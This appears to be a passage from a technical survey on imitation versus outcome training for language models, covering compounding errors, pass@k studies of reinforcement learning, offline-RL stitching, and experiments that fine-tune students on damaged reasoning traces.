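In Super Mario Bros., the cloned student often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so it never demonstrated what to do when pressed against one. Again, more demonstrations didn't help. The student trained with DAgger eventually learned to free itself and covered about 3,000 units per stage, with stages averaging 4,200 to 4,300 units long.

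### A bound with no horizon term

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reached a very different result for ordinary behaviour cloning. They measure a student's *regret*, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the student's. Let n be the number of demonstrations, R the largest possible total reward, and Π the set of policies that the student could learn, with |Π| its size. The classical analysis gives a regret of at most about

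R · H · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

and theirs gives at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where δ is the probability that the bound fails. Their bound doesn't contain H. For a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations, a maximum reward of 1 and a δ of 5%, the two bounds are:

| Horizon | Classical bound | Foster and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.084 | 0.014 |
| 500 | 0.84 | 0.014 |
| 5,000 | 8.4 | 0.014 |

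The classical formula leaves out a constant factor, so the important difference between the columns is how they grow. At 5,000 steps the classical bound is above 1, the maximum possible regret, so it is useless.

The new bound requires a deterministic expert whose policy is in Π and a student trained with the *log loss*, the usual loss for next-token prediction. To keep log|Π| from growing with the horizon, the student also has to use the same parameters at every step instead of learning a separate policy for each one.

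The horizon disappears because a student that has agreed with a deterministic expert so far is in the same state the expert would be in. Its first mistake therefore always happens in a state the expert could have reached. Each full demonstration is then a single test, which a policy passes only if it matches every step. A policy that goes wrong somewhere in 5% of attempts would have only a 0.0035% chance of matching 200 demonstrations, whether they have 50 steps or 5,000. The log|Π| term accounts for the greater chance that some bad policy passes by luck when there are many candidates.

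The classical argument for quadratic growth holds the error rate per step fixed as the task gets longer. But a student with a 1% error rate would differ from the demonstrator at least once in 63% of 100-step demonstrations and 99% of 500-step ones, so longer demonstrations also make its errors easier to detect. Rajaraman and colleagues found that behaviour cloning performs perfectly after a single demonstration on the example Ross and Bagnell used to show quadratic growth. The example shows how much a given error rate can hurt performance, but not that a student with suitable data would have that error rate.

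If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals H and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. This is slower than quadratic growth, and Foster and colleagues prove that, in general, even a student that can consult the expert can't do better.

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that, on some tasks with |S| states, every method that learns from N demonstrations loses at least about |S|H²/N, even if the student can ask the expert for labels as DAgger does. This quadratic growth is consistent with Foster and colleagues' formula because the bound allows the expert a completely different policy at each step. The student then has H separate policies to learn, so log|Π| is proportional to H, and multiplying it by an R of H gives H². Knowing exactly how the environment responds to each action can reduce the loss to about |S|H^1.5/N, because the student can then work out where its actions will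 lead.

Consulting the expert can still help for reasons that have little to do with task length. Foster and colleagues built two-step tasks in which the expert's behaviour is very hard to imitate but its action values are easy to use. A student that received these values for the states it reached itself learned the task in a few attempts. Adding the same values to recorded demonstrations didn't help. A teacher's knowledge of which actions deserve credit may therefore be much more useful if the student can ask for it while practising.

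Foster and colleagues also tested their theory by training student networks to copy expert networks of the same design, which ensured that the student could represent the expert. They varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game BeamRider. Regret stayed about the same in Walker2d and fell slightly in BeamRider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

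Regret did rise with the horizon in two other tasks, slightly in a simple driving game and more when a small transformer had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues argue that longer bracket sequences need a more complex policy, which makes Π larger. This is plausible, because a rough measure of the expert network's complexity also rose with length. Still, errors grew most clearly in the bracket task, which was the only one that involved generating text.

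### Small students and large teachers

Training a small language model on a larger one's reasoning traces meets several of Foster and colleagues' conditions. SFT uses the log loss, a transformer uses the same parameters at every position, and a single score for the final answer keeps R at 1. But the student may not be able to represent the teacher's policy, and developers usually sample the teacher's answers at random, so the teacher isn't deterministic.

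Randomness in the expert's actions is the smaller problem. Foster and colleagues show that with a random expert, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it can take four times as many. If the only reward comes at the end, the regret bound still has no horizon term. If there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the horizon, even if the student can consult the expert.

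The problem is more serious when the teacher is outside Π, which researchers call *misspecification*. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of distilling a strong teacher into a weaker student. It measures the difference between two models by the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions of complete answers, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if the models never write the same answer. Even if some version of the student is within ε² of the teacher, next-token prediction can produce another version whose distance is proportional to ε² · H, where H is the answer length in tokens. If the best possible student is at a distance of 0.001, the trained one could be at around 0.5 for 500-token answers, ignoring constant factors.

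When the teacher's answers include a small share that the student can't reproduce, training may make the student worse at the answers it could have copied well. The loss adds up over every token, so one long answer that the student can't imitate can outweigh many small errors elsewhere.

DAgger and on-policy distillation don't necessarily stop copying errors from growing with task length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no method that adds up a separate loss at each step, including the losses used in online imitation, can avoid an error factor proportional to the number of steps, H, in the worst case. A more complicated statistical method can avoid this factor, but it takes too much computation to be practical. The size of the problem also depends on how the student differs from the teacher. Foster and colleagues still get a bound with no separate horizon term if the difference is measured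 by a stricter distance, which heavily penalises a student for giving very low probability to something the teacher does. But that distance covers the whole answer and can itself grow with length.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found evidence for this explanation in partially observable tasks, where the student can't see everything relevant to its decision. As the horizon increased from 50 to 450 steps, behaviour cloning got much worse, even after the researchers adjusted for the size of the rewards and for errors in predicting actions. DAgger was less sensitive to the horizon. Foster and colleagues had seen little effect of horizon in similar tasks when the student could represent the expert, so the paper suggests that misspecification may matter more than a shortage of demonstrations.

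It may also explain why more laps didn't help in Super Tux Kart. Ross and colleagues trained students that computed their actions as simple linear functions of the image, which probably couldn't represent a human driver's policy. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which the student didn't have.

Noisy demonstrations can cause even faster growth. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a student that sees only a corrupted version of the expert's policy. The number of demonstrations it needs can grow exponentially with the horizon, whereas on-policy methods avoid exponential growth, and in some cases their requirements don't depend on the horizon at all. This could be because a noisy expert rarely completes a long task without a mistake. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps, fewer than one in a hundred 500-step demonstrations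 contains no mistakes, so the student hardly ever sees the later states of a correct attempt.

Robots have a further problem because their movements vary continuously. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors can grow exponentially in such tasks, whatever method the student uses to learn from ordinary demonstrations. This is a worst case, and errors did not grow in Walker2d, which also has continuous movements. Language models choose from a fixed set of tokens, so these results don't apply directly to them.

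### Mistakes that more demonstrations can leave in place

A student can predict the expert's actions accurately for the wrong reason. Suppose a dashboard light comes on whenever a driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that show the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on. It does very well on the recordings, but when it drives by itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it never brakes. More recordings from the same car would contain the same correlation. This problem is called *causal confusion*, after a 2019 paper by De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine that Foster and colleagues cite among the known problems with learning from recordings.

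The student's own previous action can mislead it in the same way. If an expert repeats its last action 95% of the time, a student that always repeats its last action is 95% accurate on the recordings, yet it never starts, stops or turns. Having the expert label the states the student reaches can correct this, because the expert would tell the student to brake while the light was still off.

Language models can also continue the pattern of their own past mistakes. Sinha and colleagues showed this with the task in which a model adds numbers to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They marked an answer as correct if the model had added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

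When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100. Inserting more errors into those answers made the models less accurate, even though the amount of text stayed the same. Length alone also made smaller models less accurate. Increasing model size largely fixed the length problem but not the effect of earlier errors, which Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*.

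Next-token prediction probably contributes to compounding errors, since another mistake is a likely continuation of a text full of mistakes. Adding more flawless demonstrations wouldn't necessarily help, since they contain no recoveries from mistakes. Reasoning traces are better because teachers such as R1 often make mistakes and then correct them, but a smaller student may make different mistakes from its teacher.

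### Whether outcome-trained models hold up better

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't show self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. If so, training on outcomes fixes self-conditioning, while imitation leaves it in place.

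However, the software also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation at each turn. Their new reasoning didn't refer to their previous answers, so they may have avoided the errors simply by starting afresh. A test on Gemma 3, which wasn't reasoning in this way, supports this explanation. The model stayed accurate for longer, without further training, when the researchers kept only the most recent turns in view. This worked because the model needed only the latest total from earlier turns, which isn't true of most long tasks.

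Models that were only prompted to reason before each answer still did worse after earlier errors, and they stopped reasoning altogether when their previous reasoning was removed. Reinforcement learning may therefore help by teaching a model to reason again at every turn. But some of the Qwen3 models may have learned this habit by copying, since the Qwen team found that on-policy distillation worked better than reinforcement learning for a smaller model.

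Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed no more than six. R1, which started from the same base model, managed over 100, but it could write out its reasoning first and had been trained on both traces and outcomes. Among other reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and GPT-5 managed at least 2,100. This range suggests that much depends on factors other than whether a model has had outcome training.

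METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. In 2025, it found that this length was doubling about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Copying errors evidently haven't imposed a fixed limit on task length, but developers combine copying and outcome training in ways they often don't disclose, so the trend doesn't show which method is responsible for the growth.

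A direct test would start with one base model and a task that can get longer without any step getting harder, such as keeping a running total. One copy of the model would learn by SFT on a teacher's answers, another by on-policy distillation from the same teacher, and a third from outcome rewards alone. Each copy would train until it got 99.9% of steps right on short tasks. If its per-step accuracy stayed the same on longer tasks, it would complete about 90% of 100-step tasks and 37% of 1,000-step tasks.

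The researchers would run the longer tasks with and without inserted errors, and treat earlier reasoning the same way for all three students. They would also repeat the experiment with a student as large as the teacher and a much smaller one. If only the smaller SFT student fell below the predicted success rates, its limited capacity would be the likely cause. If the larger SFT student also fell below them while the outcome-trained one didn't, the problem would be copying from recordings. If the student trained by on-policy distillation did as well as the one trained on outcomes, the benefit would come from practising in states it reached itself, which doesn't require an outcome reward.

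## Whether outcome training adds solutions that copying does not

A language model that does better on long problems after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may just be more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally. In the second case, the structure of its long solutions comes from text it copied during pretraining, and the outcome rewards only selected among those solutions. Several groups of researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem.

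### Counting successes over many attempts

The usual measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. Training that raises its success rate to 50% therefore adds 49 points at pass@1 but only 8 at pass@256. Training that makes a previously unsolvable problem easy adds many points to both. If a trained model's lead over its base model disappears as k grows, most of that lead came from better odds on problems the base model could already solve.

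Accuracy and pass@k can even rank two models in opposite orders. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, give this example with three problems:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 90% | 0.3% | 60.1% | 84.5% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 100% |

To estimate pass@k, researchers often generate n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that k answers drawn from the n would include a correct one:

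1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Two correct answers out of 256 give a pass@128 of about 75%.

A language model gives every text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would eventually solve every problem. Kim and colleagues therefore count a problem as within a model's reach only if p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is above a small threshold, typically between 0.1% and 1%. If 256 attempts all fail, p is below about 1.2% with 95% confidence. In this research, a "new" ability means solving problems that the base model solves less than about once in a hundred or a thousand attempts. Learning the 20-choice corridor would easily count as a new ability, since random play has only a 0.1% chance of solving it in 1,024 attempts.

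### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 and Llama models got 128 to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when only a few attempts were counted, but the base models caught up and overtook them as more were counted. This happened even to DAPO-32B, the best zero-RL model on AIME 2024 in Hu and colleagues' comparison.

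In a run of their own, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others. The scores, in percent, were:

| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

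Training nearly tripled accuracy on the test problems, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved about 43 fewer of them than the base model. In a similar comparison, making the trained model's output more random until its entropy matched the base model's didn't close the gap.

Yue and colleagues overstate their results when they write that base models "consistently" outperform models trained with reinforcement learning at large k. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms they compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model at pass@256 on the test problems, and all six slightly beat it on MATH-500. But a tie still fits their main claim that reinforcement learning added no solutions.

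They also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and a version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, likewise found that after reinforcement learning, more problems became unsolvable for the model than became solvable.

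Yue and colleagues then measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers. They used *perplexity*, which is 1 if a model is certain of every token and 4 if, on average, it is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities as low as those of its own more typical answers. This is weak evidence because the test covered only two AIME problems.

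Their explanation is that there are vastly more possible texts than possible moves in Go or Atari. A language model can find rewards only by staying close to what it already tends to write, because attempts that stray far are usually nonsense. Rewarding those attempts makes the familiar text even more likely. On this account, a language model's long solutions come from pretraining, while an Atari agent that starts from random play has to discover its own.

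By contrast, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts per problem (k) that Yue and colleagues tried. This reverses the usual idea that copying gives a model its start and training on outcomes takes it further. The small model's new solutions came from copying R1, although R1 had itself learned much of its reasoning from outcomes.

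### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model whose reasoning is plausible but unsound could therefore look very capable when k, the number of attempts per problem, is large.

Yue and colleagues read the answers to the hardest solved problems by hand to check whether the reasoning was sound. On a school-level test, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning. The base model then had sound solutions for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six.

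Their marking may have been generous. One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct examples reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel out. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The model was not just guessing, because its equation was right, but a stricter marker would have marked the solution wrong.

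The base models also caught up on programming problems. Guessing can't explain that result, because a program has to pass every test, which is very unlikely to happen by luck. The overall pattern is therefore probably real, though the exact AIME scores at 1,024 attempts are weak evidence.

### When distillation extends a model's reach

Kim and colleagues investigated why reinforcement learning improves accuracy but not pass@k. They compared two small Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems. On MATH-500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.2%, while its pass@256 went from 97.2% to 97.0%. Pass@256 had little room to rise, but results on individual problems were more informative.

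Before training, the model solved 18 of the problems between one and four times in 256 attempts. After training, it never solved three of these. If a problem has two successes in 256, a group of eight answers contains a correct one only about 6% of the time. So GRPO usually learns nothing from such a problem, while training on easier problems keeps changing the weights that the rare solutions to the harder one depend on.

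Reinforcement learning did more than make the model repeat its old answers more often, however. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on up to eight of its own correct answers per problem, and its test accuracy rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they instead used correct answers from the version trained with reinforcement learning, it rose to 74.2%, almost matching that version's 74.8%. They conclude that the trained model writes good answers that were absent from the base model's output. This goes beyond the evidence, because the base model may have written such answers very rarely. But outcome training clearly produced answers worth copying, and the base model could learn from them without outcome training of its own.

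They next asked why distillation can raise pass@k. A teacher's answers contain both a way of reasoning and knowledge of mathematics, so they tried to pass on only the way of reasoning. They took the problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter base model had solved at least once in 256 attempts, collected up to four correct answers to each from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and fine-tuned the base model on them. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 60% to 68%, but at large k the base model matched the fine-tuned model and on some tests beat it. Seven of the 18 hard problems went from rarely solved to never solved.

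DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size did better. On AIME 2025 it reached a pass@256 of 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model, whose score did not improve with another 256 attempts. The distilled model's success rate dropped to zero on only two of the 18 hard problems.

Kim and colleagues infer that distillation helps a model solve new problems only when it adds new knowledge. Their experiment can't establish this, because the two students they compared also differed in other ways. DeepSeek's student had trained on about 800,000 examples from a stronger teacher, and theirs on at most 30,000. The extra examples may have taught longer or better strategies for hard problems as well as facts. The safer conclusion is that demonstrations of problems a student can already solve do little to help it solve new ones.

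*Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that even a teacher often just brings out what the student already has. The study ran on-policy distillation with nine teacher-student pairs, but let the teacher score only one or two tokens of each answer, about 0.05% of the total, and measured the students at up to 128 attempts. Usually, scoring only the tokens on which teacher and student disagreed most worked at least as well as scoring every token. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way beat its 4-billion-parameter teacher on AIME 2025. Some of the best students became less similar to their teachers, as measured by reverse KL. Such students can hardly have copied long solutions piece by piece, so they probably already had much of what they needed.

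### Longer training on harder problems

One objection to Yue and colleagues is that they trained their models too briefly, and on mathematics the base models already knew well. ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, is the best-known attempt to go beyond those limits. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) cites it for gains on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models do badly.

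In *Scaling Up RL*, a separate Nvidia report, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe how such training works. They trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model for about 16,000 GPU hours on roughly 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Like many developers, they penalised drift from a reference copy of the model. Over time this penalty held back useful changes, so they replaced the reference with the current model whenever progress stalled or scores fell.

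In *Scaling Up RL*, single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the original model put its answers in the wrong kind of marker even on easy arithmetic. On the harder puzzle categories, the trained model often made no meaningful progress, and the researchers suggest that it lacked the skills or knowledge and might need a better cold start. Long training clearly kept improving the model, but *Scaling Up RL* doesn't compare it with the original when both get many attempts per problem (large k), so the trained model could still be finding the same solutions more often.

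Zhang and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by controlling all of their models' training data. They trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths and tested the models on problems requiring up to 20 operations. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

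On problems of 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 but never pass@128, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The base models already solved nearly all of these problems within 128 attempts, so pass@128 had almost no room to improve. On longer problems, the result depended on the training problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, raised pass@128 by up to 42% on both that range and the 15-to-20 range. Training on much easier or much harder problems didn't reliably have this effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues against Yue and colleagues.

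These results are less contradictory than they look, because improving at each step of a long task can let a model complete a task it almost never completed before. Suppose a task has five steps, and the base model can already do each one, but only 1% of the time. It completes the whole task once in ten billion attempts, so its pass@256 is practically zero. If training raises the success rate on each step to 50%, the model completes the task in about 3% of attempts, and its pass@256 is almost 100%.

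The basic steps still had to come from pretraining. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues moved the stories to a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, and varied how many simple two-operation examples from that setting the model saw in pretraining. With none, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the new setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems of 20 operations. Many of the correct solutions to the harder problems also had a structure unlike those the model had seen in the old setting. The models apparently learned from outcomes how to combine steps from pretraining into longer solutions.

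In a third experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared copying and outcome training directly, using the same amount of compute. They trained models on worked solutions of 11 to 14 operations, on outcome rewards for problems of the same length, or on mixtures of the two. On new problems of that length, mostly copying with a little reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, a small share of copying followed by heavy reinforcement learning worked much better, at both pass@1 and pass@128, and beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. This is the best evidence so far that outcome training can add solutions that copying doesn't, though it comes from tiny models and artificial problems.

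Kim and colleagues showed that a student that copies an outcome-trained model can match its teacher's accuracy. No comparison yet shows whether the student would also match it at large k or on problems longer than any it had copied. Zhang and colleagues' stories would suit this test, because the researchers know exactly what each model has seen. If the student matched its teacher on 20-operation problems, only the first model would need outcome training. If it fell behind as problems got longer, outcome training would have taught the teacher something that the student didn't learn from copying finished answers.

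### Combining parts of different demonstrations

There are also theoretical reasons to expect outcomes to add something, even when the learner has only recordings and never acts for itself.

Suppose one recording goes from A through B to C, which is worth 0, and another goes from D through B to E, which is worth 1. At B, half the recordings continue to C and half to E, so a cloned policy that starts at A reaches E half the time. Copying only the successful recording would teach the policy to go to E from B, but would give it no example of what to do at A.

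Q-learning can combine the two recordings. It learns that moving from B to E is worth 1 and moving from B to C is worth 0, so the best value available at B is 1. It then uses the first recording to pass this value back to the move from A to B. The resulting policy always goes from A through B to E, a route that neither recording contains. In *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns from fixed recordings with rewards, this is called *stitching*.

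With one fork, the cloned policy is less reliable, but a second attempt would often succeed. The difference grows with the length of the task. If a task has 20 such forks in a row, each with its own reward, and the recordings split evenly at each, a cloned policy collects every reward about once in a million attempts, while Q-learning can still learn the right choice at every fork.

This advantage requires both recordings to pass through the same situation, B, and B to include everything that matters later. If the door to E opens with a key found on the route through D, an agent from A will find the door locked. The endings must also depend on the choice at B. If chance decides between C and E, both recordings show the same action with different results, and neither contains a better choice. Hester and colleagues also found with DQfD that the learned values of actions that no recording contains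 can be very wrong.

Language models do not literally meet the first condition, because each new token only adds to the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. A model can still benefit from stitching if it treats two openings as equivalent, for example because both reduce a problem to the same equation. But that depends on how well the network generalises, and a cloned network may generalise in the same way. Stitching is therefore a better argument for outcome learning in games, robotics and other settings where different routes lead to the same state.

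### Why checking may be easier to learn than doing

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make an argument that does apply to language models. They studied fine-tuning on human preferences, where people mark the better of two answers. A developer can train the policy directly on these judgements, or can first train a *reward model*, which predicts which answer people would prefer, and then train the policy on the reward model's scores for answers the policy generates.

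In Swamy and colleagues' experiments on summarising text, training a policy on its own practice attempts worked better than training without them, even with the same preferences, starting model and training algorithm. Extra training steps didn't account for the gap, and nearly tripling the number of practice prompts barely changed the result. In theory, practice shouldn't help, because the attempts bring in no new human judgements, and Swamy and colleagues prove that both methods produce the same policy under idealised assumptions.

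Swamy and colleagues suggest that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to judge from fewer examples. In a maze, for instance, a few successful routes are enough to teach a learner that a good path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to copy a policy it has to learn the right direction in every square. Once the learner has a simple reward model, it only needs to consider the policies that score highly under it, which are far fewer than all possible policies. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones did. Swamy and colleagues tested several other explanations and found the least evidence against this one, so it is plausible but not proven.

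They expect the same argument to hold for learning from demonstrations. If so, a student could learn more from demonstrations by working out what they achieve and practising towards it than by copying each action. In mathematics and programming, developers often have a reliable checker from the start, so the model doesn't need to learn a judge. Each check also adds information that the demonstrations lack. If the explanation is right, this advantage of practice over copying should disappear on tasks that are as hard to judge as to do.

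## What a student learns from a reasoning trace

A student that copies its teacher's reasoning might learn to check its results and abandon approaches that fail, or it might only learn to write "wait" every few lines. Researchers have tested this by damaging traces in specific ways before training students on them.

The concern goes back to 2023, when many developers fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) found that such models picked up ChatGPT's confident style and that people rated them close to ChatGPT. On standard tests, however, they closed little of the gap with ChatGPT except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

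A chat answer usually leaves out the work behind it, so a student that can't do that work learns only what the result should look like. A reasoning trace divides the work into steps small enough to reproduce, and often includes wrong turns and corrections. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on short worked solutions and on long traces. Training on the short solutions lowered its AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 13.3%, while training on the long traces raised it to 40.0%. The two sets came from different sources, so the length of the reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

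### Damaged traces

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues collected 4,618 traces with correct answers from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model. They damaged the traces in various ways and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the student on each version. They also tried an equal number of traces that ended in wrong answers. The average scores on four mathematics tests were:

| Traces used for fine-tuning | Average score | Change from untrained model |
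|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2 | – |
| Undamaged | 66.3 | +12.1 |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1 | +8.9 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | +8.8 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 | +7.8 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 | −51.5 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | +1.9 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 | −4.7 |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | −9.7 |

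The paper gives the untrained model's average as 56.7, but its four scores average 54.2.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace is critical, which is well supported, but their claim that the content of its steps has minimal impact is too strong. Training on traces with wrong answers reduced the student's gain by about a quarter, and replacing 70% of the digits in the traces reduced it by more than a third. Traces that end in a wrong answer can also contain many correct steps.

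The student may cope with damaged digits by averaging out the noise rather than by ignoring the content. When 70% of digits are random, the correct digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched, plus a tenth of the 70%), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies and picks the most likely digit will still be right. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, so the student cannot learn which one is correct.

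Some students learned only the outward form of reasoning. A student trained on traces with shuffled steps began more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider. A student trained on traces with two-thirds of the steps deleted used such words 45 times as often as the untrained model and wrote answers nine times as long, but its average score was only 53.5.

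### Right habits and wrong answers

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues investigated which habits a model needs before outcome training can improve it. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. The models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked much more often than Llama.

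The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on traces from Claude 3.5 Sonnet that demonstrated checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. After the same PPO training, Llama did about as well as Qwen. Traces that showed these habits but reached only wrong answers worked equally well. Traces of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at 30% to 35%, so the gain didn't come just from writing more.

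Rewarding success can reinforce a habit such as backtracking only if the model already does it in some of its attempts. Suppose a model backtracks in 10% of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Backtracking then appears in 25% of the successful attempts, so rewarding success makes it more common.

Wrong answers in the traces did no harm here, partly because PPO came afterwards and rewarded correct ones. Llama had copied four habits from the traces, which were checking, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards. By rewarding outcomes, PPO strengthened checking and backtracking, which were useful in this game, and made the other two rarer.

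Gandhi and colleagues got a similar improvement without Countdown examples by further training Llama on mathematical web text rich in these habits. Varied habits also seem to help students that get no outcome training. When building the NaturalThoughts collection, Li and colleagues found that students learned more per example from difficult problems whose traces used a wider range of strategies.

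### Reasoning from the wrong problem

A more radical test is to train a model on traces unrelated to the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained 0.5-billion-parameter models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each trace listed the squares that A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, examined. Models trained on traces from other mazes solved about as many mazes as models trained on the correct traces, and did better on unfamiliar types of maze. *Position* (2025), from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the traces may help a model more than their meaning does.

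In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) found a clear limit to this. They trained 124-million-parameter models on artificial word problems that took up to 15 operations to solve. Every answer was a whole number from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 would score about 15%.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 58.0 |
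| From other problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 17.4 |
| 10% of tokens shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 60.1 |
| 30% of tokens shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 27.8 |

The 81.7% comes mostly from short problems. Models trained on unrelated traces solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but on long problems they did little better than always answering 0. A small network can apparently work out a few operations internally, whatever it writes, but needs a relevant trace to work out more. The model trained on lightly shuffled traces never wrote a trace that passed the researchers' checks, but 90% of the tokens in its training traces were still in place, so it could still learn from their meaning.

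Mazes may have given a different result because the answer is a list of moves, so a model can work through the maze one move at a time while writing its answer. When the answer is a single number, the model has to do that work in the trace or inside the network. Neither group tested this explanation. The maze result also didn't hold for Li and colleagues' much larger student, which performed worse than before training after learning from traces that contained steps from other problems.

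### Familiar steps in new combinations

A student may learn a way of working and still be unable to use it on a new kind of problem. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) argued in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* that copying usually has this result. They trained models on a card game and a navigation task, then changed rules such as the values of the face cards. Models trained on outcomes handled the new rules, while models trained by SFT got worse. The researchers still needed some SFT first to make the models' output stable enough for reinforcement learning.

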